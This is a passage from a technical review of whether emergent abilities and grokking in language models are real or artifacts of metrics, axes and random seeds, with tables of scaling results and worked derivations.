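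- **Random sampling.** The formula p = e^(−L) applies when the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If it always picks the likeliest token, a small change in probability can turn a wrong token into a right one, and the rise can be steeper. Schaeffer and colleagues ran their arithmetic tests both ways.
- **No floor.** The loss has to be able to approach zero. This is reasonable for a sum with one correct answer, but not for a question with several good answers.
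- **Only size changes.** If larger models also get more training data, the loss may fall faster with N than size alone would explain.

The GPT-3 paper gives results for eight model sizes, so its scores can be compared with the formula. These are the scores for two-digit addition, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Parameters | Exact match |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 4.1% |
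| 760 million | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 100% |

No single exponent fits these numbers. The implied β is about 0.2 between 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, but about 1.9 between 6.7 billion and 13 billion. Each model was tested on 2,000 problems, so sampling error is much too small to explain the difference.

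Changing the metric would not remove the bend either. If each answer has three tokens and errors are independent and equally likely, the scores imply an average edit distance of 2.2 at 125 million parameters, 1.5 at 6.7 billion and 0.5 at 13 billion. The first 54-fold increase in size removes 0.7 errors per answer, and the next doubling removes one. These edit distances are estimated from exact-match scores, not measured, and an unusually good 13-billion-parameter model or a tendency to pick the likeliest token could account for part of the change. But if the estimates are roughly right, GPT-3's accuracy on individual tokens also improved much faster after 6.7 billion parameters than before.

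## Which sharp jumps remain when the metric is changed?

Some critics of the metric explanation accept that rescoring smooths the curves but deny that this makes the jumps unimportant or predictable. Others have tested models with continuous metrics and still found thresholds.

### When only a complete answer counts

Wei agrees that some abilities look sudden under exact match but improve smoothly under another metric. However, someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

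Many longer tasks are also all-or-nothing, because a single wrong step can spoil the result. The same can be true of dangerous abilities, since a pathogen recipe that would be disastrous if fully correct may be harmless if it is only nearly correct.

This reply is compatible with the argument of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. A model can change gradually, as they argue, while what it is good for changes suddenly, as Wei argues. Such a jump can matter, but its usefulness is no reason to think that anything abrupt happened inside the network.

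The argument is also weaker for some tasks than for others. Few people need a model to pick a letter from A to D, so accuracy on a multiple-choice test matters mainly as a sign of knowledge that people would use in other ways. When wrong answers are easy to detect, even a low success rate can be useful. A model that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer in 100 attempts.

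Wei also responds to the criticism that the curves look abrupt only because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. He redrew one of the survey's graphs with a linear axis, and the rise between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters was still visible. He still defends the logarithmic axis because developers increase model size by multiples. PaLM, for example, has versions with 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

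### Could anyone have predicted the rise?

A researcher who has already seen the results can rescale the vertical axis until almost any rising curve looks straight, so a smooth curve found afterwards is weak evidence that the rise was predictable.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not invent their metrics to remove the sharp jumps. The Brier score dates from 1950, BIG-Bench already used it, and partial credit for a nearly correct answer is a natural idea. But they did not use these metrics to predict a large model's score from the scores of smaller models.

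Wei describes a test that would settle the question. Researchers would use the loss and accuracy of several small models to predict the loss of a large one, then convert that loss into an exact-match score. Both steps are difficult. If the forecast for a ten-token answer is a 90% chance of getting each token right, but the true figure could be anywhere from 87% to 93%, exact match could be anywhere from 25% to 48%. The conversion is hard to calibrate if every small model scores zero.

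When he wrote his reply, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this could be done. He wrote that GPT-4's loss on some evaluations could be predicted from models that used a thousandth of the compute, while other behaviours could not be predicted even from models that used half the compute.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, checked whether thresholds remain when the metric is changed. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 3 trillion tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer, basic design, and mixture of English and Chinese text. Du and colleagues tested them on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss.

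On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores began to climb. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (math word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Checkpoints from the models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curve, so a small model late in training performed like a large one earlier in training. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against compute instead, the three models followed different curves on most tasks.

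The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues helps explain this, because it gives the same loss for different combinations of size and training length. With the corrected constants, these are the numbers of tokens that models of four sizes would need to reach a loss of 2.2:

| Parameters | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | Never gets there (its loss levels off at 2.22) |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 trillion |
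| 7 billion | 95 billion |
| 70 billion | 31 billion |

The same pattern applies to Du and colleagues' models, though the exact numbers don't, because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer. Suppose an ability requires a loss below 2.2, and a developer trains all four models on 300 billion tokens. The two larger models would have the ability and the two smaller ones would not, so the ability would seem to depend on size. With five times as much training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would gain it too, but no amount of training would be enough for the smallest.

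Du and colleagues therefore propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models with lower pretraining loss have and models with higher loss lack.

To test the metric explanation, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option started to improve only once the loss passed the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options a 25% probability. A model can improve that much just by making less extreme guesses, since always putting all its probability on option A would average 1.5 if each letter is correct equally often. The models beat 0.75 only after their loss passed the threshold. Havlík thinks this moves the dispute from whether a metric is continuous to how a score compares with the task's baseline.

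Du and colleagues make the same objection to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which made LaMDA's jumps on four tasks disappear by switching to the Brier score. They suspect that the plotted scores were divided by the number of answer options, because one score would otherwise be implausibly low. If they are right, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest LaMDA model would beat those baselines. The smooth curves would then mostly show small models becoming less confident in wrong answers.

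Their own results are better evidence that emergent abilities are unpredictable than that they appear sharply. Past the threshold, scores rose gradually as the loss fell, but the flat part of the curve can't be used to predict where the rise will begin.

They also did not rescore GSM8K with a continuous metric. Its problems take several steps, so exact match on the final answer could stay near zero while a model improved at each step. The threshold for word problems could therefore still be an effect of the metric.

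The answer format might also contribute to the flat part of the MMLU curve. In the standard version, a model has to answer with a letter, and it might know some of the answers before it can match them to letters. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) also uses a version in which the answer is the text of the option. However, scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start in Du and colleagues' experiments, so format alone probably doesn't explain the flat part. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU and C-Eval have a threshold because these tests are harder.

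*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports similar evidence from much smaller networks. Transformers of several sizes learned to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Larger ones learned this from fewer examples, but networks of nearly every size learned it at about the same loss. In one comparison, the smallest network learned it at a loss about 0.02 higher.

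However, loss stops being a reliable guide to task performance when the data or the training method changes. Berti and colleagues describe two models that were trained further on Basque text, one with some English mixed in. They were equally good at predicting unseen Basque, but only the model also trained on English improved suddenly on a benchmark, by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in the strength of weight decay during pretraining. In three of the five groups tested, some models with a lower pretraining loss did worse on reasoning tasks after further training.

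### Identical models with different outcomes

Most graphs of emergence show one training run for each model size, so they can't show how much of a jump is luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their seeds. They used two tasks:

- **Addition**, with 200 seeds for each size. The networks trained on examples of length up to 35 and took a test at length 40. They wrote each answer backwards, with hints marking the position of each digit.
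- **Counting**, with 250 seeds for each size. The networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and took a test on sequences of 60.

At many sizes, the scores formed a high cluster, from networks that had learned a method that works on longer examples, and a low cluster, from networks that had not. As size increased, more of the networks were in the high cluster.

An invented example shows how this can create a jump. Suppose that a network scores 90% if it learns the method and 0% if it doesn't, and that the chance of learning it rises steadily over five sizes:

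| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of learning the method | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many seeds | 9% | 27% | 45% | 63% | 81% |
| One possible set of single runs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. Averaging over seeds hides this jump, although no individual network scores near 45%. The most common score jumps from 0% to 90% as the chance of success passes one half.

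The addition results followed this pattern. The most common score rose sharply at a certain size while the average rose more evenly. The share of successful networks and their average score also improved gradually, apart from one larger change between two and three layers. Zhao and colleagues could pick out some seeds whose scores leapt with size and others whose scores rose almost in a straight line. (Using the same seed at two sizes does not give related starting weights, so each of these curves is really a series of independent draws.)

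The networks also fall into two clusters under a continuous metric, so exact match can't be the cause of the split. For each test answer, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the token that the network predicted worst, since one wrong token is enough to fail exact match. This loss changes continuously with the network's probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues did find a sharp size threshold in the addition task, where highly successful networks appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied the width instead. In the counting task, one-layer networks of every width scored near-perfectly at the length they had trained on but failed on longer sequences. Zhao and colleagues interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity for the task. Most seeds succeed only above that minimum, so a graph with one run per size can easily overestimate it.

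Training a full language model dozens of times would have been too expensive, so for MMLU they began with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They used 80 seeds for each mixture with the 0.5-billion-parameter model:

| Share of MMLU data | Accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter model |
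|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most seeds |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or higher |
| Over 20% | About 25% or higher for all seeds |

With 10% MMLU data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or higher. The smaller model's clusters also appeared in its loss on MMLU, and a statistical test found the split highly significant. Its ordinary training loss did not split this way.

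But 0% is far below the 25% that guessing would give. The networks in the low cluster were not answering in the required multiple-choice format. The split is therefore much better evidence of whether a network had learned the format than of whether it knew the answers.

In Zhao and colleagues' third experiment, networks had to turn English statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, giving "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?". A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, giving "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". The questions in the training data fitted both rules, but other training sentences could favour one or the other.

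When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, the three-layer networks' scores formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but it was sometimes the wrong one. The two clusters were again visible in the loss. In this task, the average also jumped, from near 0% to 80%, when the share of sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10%, even though some networks still scored 0%.

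It is unclear how often large language models split in this way. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds, and benchmark accuracy varied widely even when only the starting weights differed. But three 3-billion-parameter models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% across their benchmarks. An average over many tasks could hide a split on one of them, and neither experiment had enough seeds to reliably show two clusters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten seeds for each model size and found that abilities appear at random points in training, and earlier on average in larger models.

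If outcomes do split like this, a forecast should give both the chance that a model will learn an ability and the score it will get if it does. Old results from a single run could then be ambiguous. For example, without more runs using different random seeds, nobody can tell whether the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 was just lucky at two-digit addition.

### Scores that fall before they rise

On some tasks, scores fall over several increases in model size and then rise, forming a U-shaped curve. Wei considers these cases good examples of emergence and doubts that a new metric could make them look smooth or predictable. One such task is Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking when its outcome is already known. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023) notes that GPT-4 reversed a downward trend on this task.

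Wei is right that strict scoring of long answers can't by itself create a U-shaped curve, because if every token becomes more likely to be correct, exact match also rises, however slowly. But averaging across networks can. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, making the networks wider first lowered their average accuracy and then raised it. The average dipped because fewer networks succeeded, even though accuracy improved throughout among those that scored at least 50%.

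Averaging over questions can also produce a flat stretch followed by a rise. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models from many families on six multiple-choice tasks. For each task, they estimated by eye the training compute at which accuracy began to rise sharply (about 3 × 10²² operations on MMLU). They then sorted the questions by how well models below that threshold answered them.

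Scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions started to rise again.

Wu and Lo suggest that models get worse on hard questions when they learn a simpler, misleading task first. One question is which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option, from cold to hot without external energy, an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four options. They gave 29% to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't".

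However, the opposing trends may come partly from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. Suppose small models tend to favour option A whatever the question. Questions with A as the answer would then count as easy and the rest as hard. If this bias grew stronger with size and later faded, scores would rise and then fall on the "easy" questions, and fall and then rise on the "hard" ones, while the overall score stayed near chance. On one question from the easiest group, small models gave options A to D average probabilities of 44%, 30%, 17% and 9%, which is consistent with such a bias.

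Wu and Lo also changed the metric, to the squared difference between 1 and the correct option's share of the probability. This measure ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. The curve became smooth on Persian-QA, a BIG-Bench task, but the sharp rise remained on MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic.

They then tried to predict the rises. For each task, they fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the threshold, then extended both curves and averaged them. This method predicted the rise on MMLU, while a standard S-shaped curve did not. But they had located the threshold from the full results and chosen the type of curve to suit the shapes they had already seen, so the prediction was not made in advance.

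### Which cases each side can claim

| Case | Continuous metric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on four-digit addition | Edit distance | Smooth improvement over four model sizes |
| 56 models on Persian-QA | Squared gap on the correct option | Smooth improvement |
| LaMDA on four BIG-Bench tasks | Brier score | Smooth, but most models may have been no better than guessing |
| 56 models on MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic | Squared gap on the correct option | Still a sharp rise |
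| Du and colleagues' models on MMLU and C-Eval | Probability of the correct option; Brier score | No better than guessing until a loss of about 2.2, then a gradual climb |
| Du and colleagues' models on GSM8K | None | Unresolved |
| Small transformers on addition | Loss on the worst token | Separate clusters of successes and failures |

The first two cases fit the metric explanation, while MMLU is the best case for emergence. Two groups using different models and continuous metrics found that progress on MMLU starts only past a threshold. That threshold is in loss or compute, so it does not show that the ability needs a particular number of parameters. The clusters in the addition task support a third view, that each network either has the ability or lacks it, but the chance of having it grows gradually with size.

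Nobody yet knows what share of the claimed cases would survive a change of metric. In Schaeffer and colleagues' count, 8% of the cases were scored with something other than multiple-choice accuracy or exact match. Zhao and colleagues report this figure as the share of BIG-Bench datasets with sharp rises that remain emergent, but it does not count cases that survived rescoring.

A claim of emergence should also pass other checks besides a continuous metric. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (a different researcher) recommends separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples and looking for measurements inside the network that change before the score does. The last check is the least developed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers still can't say which jumps in behaviour come from real changes in a model's internal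 mechanisms.

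## Is the jump in grokking also an effect of measurement?

The way accuracy is measured produces the jump in some very simple models, but it doesn't explain the jump on modular arithmetic. Held-out accuracy is a thresholded metric, so the argument that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made about model size could apply to training time too. A network might get steadily closer to the right answers on held-out examples while its accuracy stays near zero, and then cross the threshold on most of them at about the same time.

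### A jump that comes from the cutoff

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a model simple enough for them to solve its training mathematically. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and learns to imitate another model of the same kind. They count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a small cutoff ε. If L is the average squared error, then

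accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

where erf is a standard function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

| Average squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 times the cutoff | 8% |
| 10 times the cutoff | 25% |
| Equal to the cutoff | 68% |
| A tenth of the cutoff | 99.8% |

Late in training, the error shrinks roughly exponentially, so the model takes about the same time to get from each row to the next. The model doesn't change abruptly when its error passes the cutoff.

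Held-out accuracy rises later because the held-out error is larger. Let λ be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. If λ is below 1, then late in training

held-out loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √λ)²

For λ = 0.9, the held-out loss is about 380 times the training loss. Both shrink at the same rate, so the held-out loss passes the cutoff later. With step size η and a very small cutoff, the wait between the two accuracies reaching 95% is about

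ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

With 1,000 inputs and a step size of 0.01, this comes to 56,000 steps for 1,111 training examples, but only 41 steps for 10,000.

Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artifact of how they define accuracy and does not reflect a change from memorisation to understanding. The 380-fold gap between training and held-out loss is real, though, and the accuracy cutoff explains only the jump, not this gap.

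*Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) reports that training and held-out accuracy both generally rise in an S-shape, and suggests that a similar threshold effect may occur more widely. But most rises from near 0% to near 100% look S-shaped, whatever their cause. A better test is whether a continuous metric improves while accuracy is flat.

### On modular arithmetic, the loss falls late too

In Power and colleagues' division run, the held-out loss got worse for about 100,000 steps before it improved. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) repeated the experiment in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* and plotted one run in three ways. On an ordinary accuracy scale, held-out performance looks flat and then rises. On a logarithmic scale, accuracy has a small early bump because the network quickly learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which covers only about 1% of the table. Accuracy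 on the other held-out entries then falls below chance as the network memorises its training data. The third plot, of the loss, shows the decline most clearly. The more sensitive measures therefore show the network getting worse during the apparent plateau rather than steadily improving.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested the metric explanation directly. They taught modular arithmetic to a Recursive Feature Machine, which is not a neural network and does not use gradient descent. It repeats three steps:

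1. It fits the training data exactly.
2. It calculates which combinations of inputs its answers depend on most.
3. It rescales the inputs to emphasise those combinations, then starts again.

Training loss is zero from the first round, so it can't be used to predict the jump. In arithmetic modulo 61, held-out accuracy and held-out squared error both stayed flat for the first 8 of 30 rounds, then changed sharply. To check whether averaging the error over all 61 answers was hiding progress on the correct one, Mallinar and colleagues plotted the error for the correct answer alone. It followed the same curve. A neural network with one hidden layer also showed a late, sharp fall in loss.

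The metric doesn't create the delay between fitting and generalising either. Researchers score training and held-out examples in the same way, so a network that handled both equally well would get equal scores on any metric. A strict metric can exaggerate a gap in performance only if one already exists.

### Restricted and excluded loss

The gradual change is inside the network. Nanda and colleagues tracked it with two progress measures, both based on the five frequencies that their finished network uses to add by rotation. At each point in training, they took the network's logits for all 113 × 113 input pairs and rewrote them as a sum of waves, using a Fourier transform. They then deleted some of the waves and recalculated the loss:

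- **Restricted loss** keeps only a constant and the 20 waves that make up the sine and cosine of the summed angle at the five frequencies. It measures how well the rotation circuit works alone.
- **Excluded loss** removes the five frequencies and keeps everything else. Nanda and colleagues calculate it on the training data. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting five hardly affects them. If the excluded loss is high, the network is relying on rotation even for examples it once memorised.

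| Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary training and held-out losses hardly moved while the other two measures showed the circuit growing gradually. But some internal changes were also fairly abrupt. In the last phase, the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply, and the weights quickly became concentrated in a few frequencies. The memorised solution disappeared much faster than the circuit formed.

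Mallinar and colleagues found gradual internal change too. In the Recursive Feature Machine, the table of important input combinations slowly developed stripes, a pattern suited to modular arithmetic, while held-out loss was still flat. They showed that this structure matters by transforming a neural network's inputs with a random striped table. Trained on 17.5% of the examples, the network reached 100% held-out accuracy within several hundred epochs. Networks without the transformation had not reached that accuracy after 3,000 epochs.

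### Hidden progress in learning parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, had already found slow internal progress on a different task. The network receives a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give the product of k of them without being told which k positions matter. If the positions are 4, 17 and 30 and the numbers there are −1, +1 and −1, the answer is +1.

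There are 19,600 possible sets of three positions among 50 numbers. Getting only two of the three relevant positions right doesn't help predict the product, because the third number is equally likely to keep the product's sign or reverse it.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this task, using new random examples at every step. Most showed a long plateau in both loss and accuracy, followed by a rapid improvement. For an idealised network with k of at least 3, they proved that

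(time until error falls to 49%) / (time until error reaches zero) ≥ 1 − c × (n/k)^(1 − k/2)

where c is a constant. Guessing gives an error of 50%, so for long strings the network spends nearly the whole run looking as if it has learned almost nothing. With four relevant positions, making the string ten times as long makes the last term ten times smaller.

Two findings count against the explanation that the network searches at random until it gets lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million training runs on a small version of the problem did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, not on which examples the network saw.

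Their theory is that the relevant positions produce a slightly different gradient from the start, and training gradually amplifies this difference. They tracked the progress using the largest change in any weight w since the start of training:

ρ(t) = max over i of |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

This measure grew during the plateau and distinguished networks learning a parity from networks training on noise. Unlike restricted loss, it can be calculated without knowing the solution.

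These runs show abrupt loss drops rather than grokking, because the networks never had a fixed training set to memorise. When Barak and colleagues used a small fixed set and weight decay, the networks grokked. The plateau also depends on the type of network. In two wide designs with polynomial units, the error fell roughly linearly from the start.

### Clearing the hurdle

Boaz Barak compared the two debates in his essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023). He imagines an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. For example, if the jumps have a standard deviation of 5 cm, raising their average height from 90 to 110 cm increases the chance of success from about 2% to 98%.

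The analogy fits Levi and colleagues' model well, but it fits parities and modular addition less well. In those cases, the loss corresponds to jump height, and it does not improve during the plateau. The gradual gain is more like growing muscle strength that has yet to produce a higher jump. The essay treats these cases as similar to the rescoring of GPT-3's arithmetic, but rescoring revealed gradual improvement in the model's answers, while the work on grokking and parities revealed it only in the weights.

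Barak does not conclude that all emergent abilities are mirages. Like Wei, he points to long tasks that fail if one step goes wrong. In principle, someone could forecast how well a model will do on each step and combine the results, but Barak notes that we may not know how to break a task into steps before we have solved it. We might then be unable to predict which new tasks a model can do, even with a perfect forecast of its loss. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show that anything sudden happens inside the model.

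### Hundreds of thousands of steps in a quarter of the graph

The horizontal axis can also make grokking look sudden. Power and colleagues plotted their division run against the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 takes up as much space as going from 100,000 to a million. The stages below are rounded:

| Stage | Steps | Share of a logarithmic axis from 100 to 1 million | Share of an ordinary axis from 0 to 1 million |
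|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the training entries | Up to 1,000 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Little held-out progress | 1,000 to 100,000 | 50% | 9.9% |
| Held-out accuracy rises | 100,000 to 1 million | 25% | 90% |

The run looks like a long wait and a quick jump on the logarithmic axis, but counted in steps, the wait is fairly short and the climb that follows is very slow.

Even a steady rise in accuracy would look abrupt on a logarithmic axis of training steps. Suppose held-out accuracy rose in a straight line from 0% at step 100,000 to 100% at step 1 million. The second half of the rise would take 450,000 steps but fill only 6.5% of the axis.

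Wei plots model size on a logarithmic axis because developers increase it by multiples. That reason doesn't apply as well to training steps, since each step takes about the same amount of compute. A logarithmic axis can still show events at step 1,000 and step 1 million on one graph, but it can't show whether the later event happened quickly.

Some grokking is fairly fast on an ordinary axis too. In Nanda and colleagues' run with weight decay, the phase containing the drop in held-out loss lasted 4,600 of 40,000 epochs, after 8,000 epochs of little change. The Recursive Feature Machine's jump came within a run of 30 rounds. Changing the axis also doesn't change the order of events. In the division run, the network had learned its training entries about 99,000 steps before it made much progress on the others.

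### Seeing it afterwards and seeing it coming

Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted loss at epoch 5,000 only because they had examined the network at the end of training. At epoch 5,000 of a new run, nobody would yet know which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Mallinar and colleagues' measures have a similar limitation, because one compares the current features with those of the finished model, and the other requires knowing that the final pattern is striped. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically work out progress measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

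Other signals can be measured during training. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that held-out accuracy becomes more variable before grokking when researchers randomly switch off parts of the network. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) dates the start of its signal to when a measure of the loss surface exceeds both ten times its early level and an absolute minimum. *ILDR* (2026) measures how clearly the network's internal representations separate different answers, and reports that weight norm usually shifts too late to be much use.

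A signal that comes before every known jump may still be a poor warning if it also appears in runs where no jump follows. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, therefore used 466 grokking runs to score warnings on how early they came and how often they were false. On ordinary runs with new seeds, the best method gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. Warnings based on weight norm also worked on ordinary runs, but their median lead fell to zero when the training method controlled the norm. Another signal had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a follow-up test that Howe had specified in advance.

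Howe also trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, and forecast when each would form induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the text. Induction heads depend on another attention head that records the previous token. The copying ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, typically 975 steps after the previous-token head's score passed 0.10, which left about 15% of the wait remaining. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, without changing it, on two new setups, and the ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20 runs.

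The rule failed on an artificial language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself. Howe had prevented ten networks from developing induction heads, but the early head still formed in all ten, so the rule gave ten false alarms. It gave none when it also required an early improvement in copying.

Howe's method shows how an explanation found after an ability appears in one network can give warning of it in another. Earlier researchers had worked out how induction heads form, so Howe knew which part of a new network to watch. If researchers don't yet understand how an ability works, they don't know which part to watch.

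## Can sudden learning during training produce a threshold in model size?

Sudden learning during training can produce a threshold in model size if larger models learn an ability in fewer steps and every model trains for the same number of steps. If training ends at step 143,000, a larger model that learns the ability at step 100,000 will have it, but a small model that would learn it at step 200,000 will not. On a graph of the finished models, the ability then seems to require the larger size, although the small model may only need more training.

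### A threshold from a fixed training length

The following derivation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a model with N parameters gains an ability suddenly at step

T(N) = T₀ × (N/N₀)^(−γ)

Here T₀ is the step at which a model of some reference size N₀ gains the ability, and γ measures how much sooner larger models do. Every model trains for D steps (D stood for tokens in earlier formulas). The smallest model to gain the ability in time is the one for which T(N) = D, and solving for N gives

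N* = N₀ × (T₀/D)^(1/γ)

Let N₀ be 10 million parameters, T₀ 400,000 steps and γ 0.5, so that a model needs four times the parameters to halve the wait. If training lasts D = 143,000 steps, T₀/D is about 2.8. Squaring this ratio gives about 7.8, so the threshold N* is about 78 million parameters.

The threshold blurs if the arrival step also varies with the seed:

| Parameters | Typical arrival step | Ability after 143,000 steps, if all seeds are alike | Chance of having it, if seeds vary |
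|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 338,000 | Missing | 2% |
| 31 million | 227,000 | Missing | 12% |
| 70 million | 151,000 | Missing | 44% |
| 160 million | 100,000 | Present | 81% |
| 410 million | 62,000 | Present | 98% |

The last column assumes that the logarithm of the arrival step follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.4, so for about two-thirds of seeds, the model learns within a factor of 1.5 of the typical step. Raising the chance of learning from 10% to 90% then takes e^(2.56σ/γ), or about 8, times as many parameters.

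N* depends on the length of training and the data, as well as on the ability. Doubling the training length would cut it to about 20 million. Better data that halved T₀ would do the same, which may partly explain why PaLM beat chance on some tasks at a smaller size than GPT-3.

### How much sooner do larger networks grok?

In small networks, grokking, a late jump in performance during training, can produce a threshold in model size. Davies and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on modular division and mapped the loss against both width and training steps. After 400,000 steps, networks of medium width had memorised the training entries but did badly on the rest, while wider ones did well on both. They call this model-wise grokking, and propose that learning follows similar patterns whether size or training time increases. One arithmetic task can't establish that in general.

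Where such a threshold falls depends heavily on γ, and estimates of γ for grokking disagree. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) trained simple networks without attention on modular arithmetic under 384 combinations of settings. The time to generalise fell only as width^−0.27. Quadrupling the width, which gave nearly ten times the parameters, would cut the time by about a third, so γ is roughly 0.17. Doubling the share of the arithmetic table used for training cut the time by a factor of four. Reruns with new seeds typically differed by about 8%, and by up to 18% for settings where grokking was uncertain. The estimate for width is the least certain because Kataria tested only three widths.

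Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a much stronger effect in two-layer transformers learning modular division. The number of epochs needed to generalise fell as parameters^−1.11, so doubling the parameters more than halved the number of epochs. In the worked example, this exponent (γ = 1.11) would put the threshold at 25 million parameters, compared with more than 4 billion for γ = 0.17.

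Song and Ye also found that grokking begins at a larger network size than the ability itself. Their smallest networks failed at the task. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set, because they found the general rule first. Only still larger networks memorised before they generalised. Memorising speeds up more with size than generalising does, and past some size it becomes faster.

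They estimated the crossing point by timing how long networks took to memorise random answers. Across ten table sizes, the estimate closely tracked the size at which all ten seeds began to show a delay, though it was typically about 48% too high. A graph of final accuracy would show no change at the crossing point, because networks on both sides of it solve the task.

### Ten seeds for each language model

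The closest test on language models is the ten-seed study by Baherwani and colleagues. Abilities appeared at random training steps, but earlier on average in larger models. The study used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of the run.

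In one task, the prompt contains a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token. A model has the ability if it gives the missing token the highest probability. All ten seeds learned this at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did.

The pattern was similar on three other tasks: finishing a word that appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Baherwani and colleagues argue that this explains why more seeds succeeded at larger sizes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

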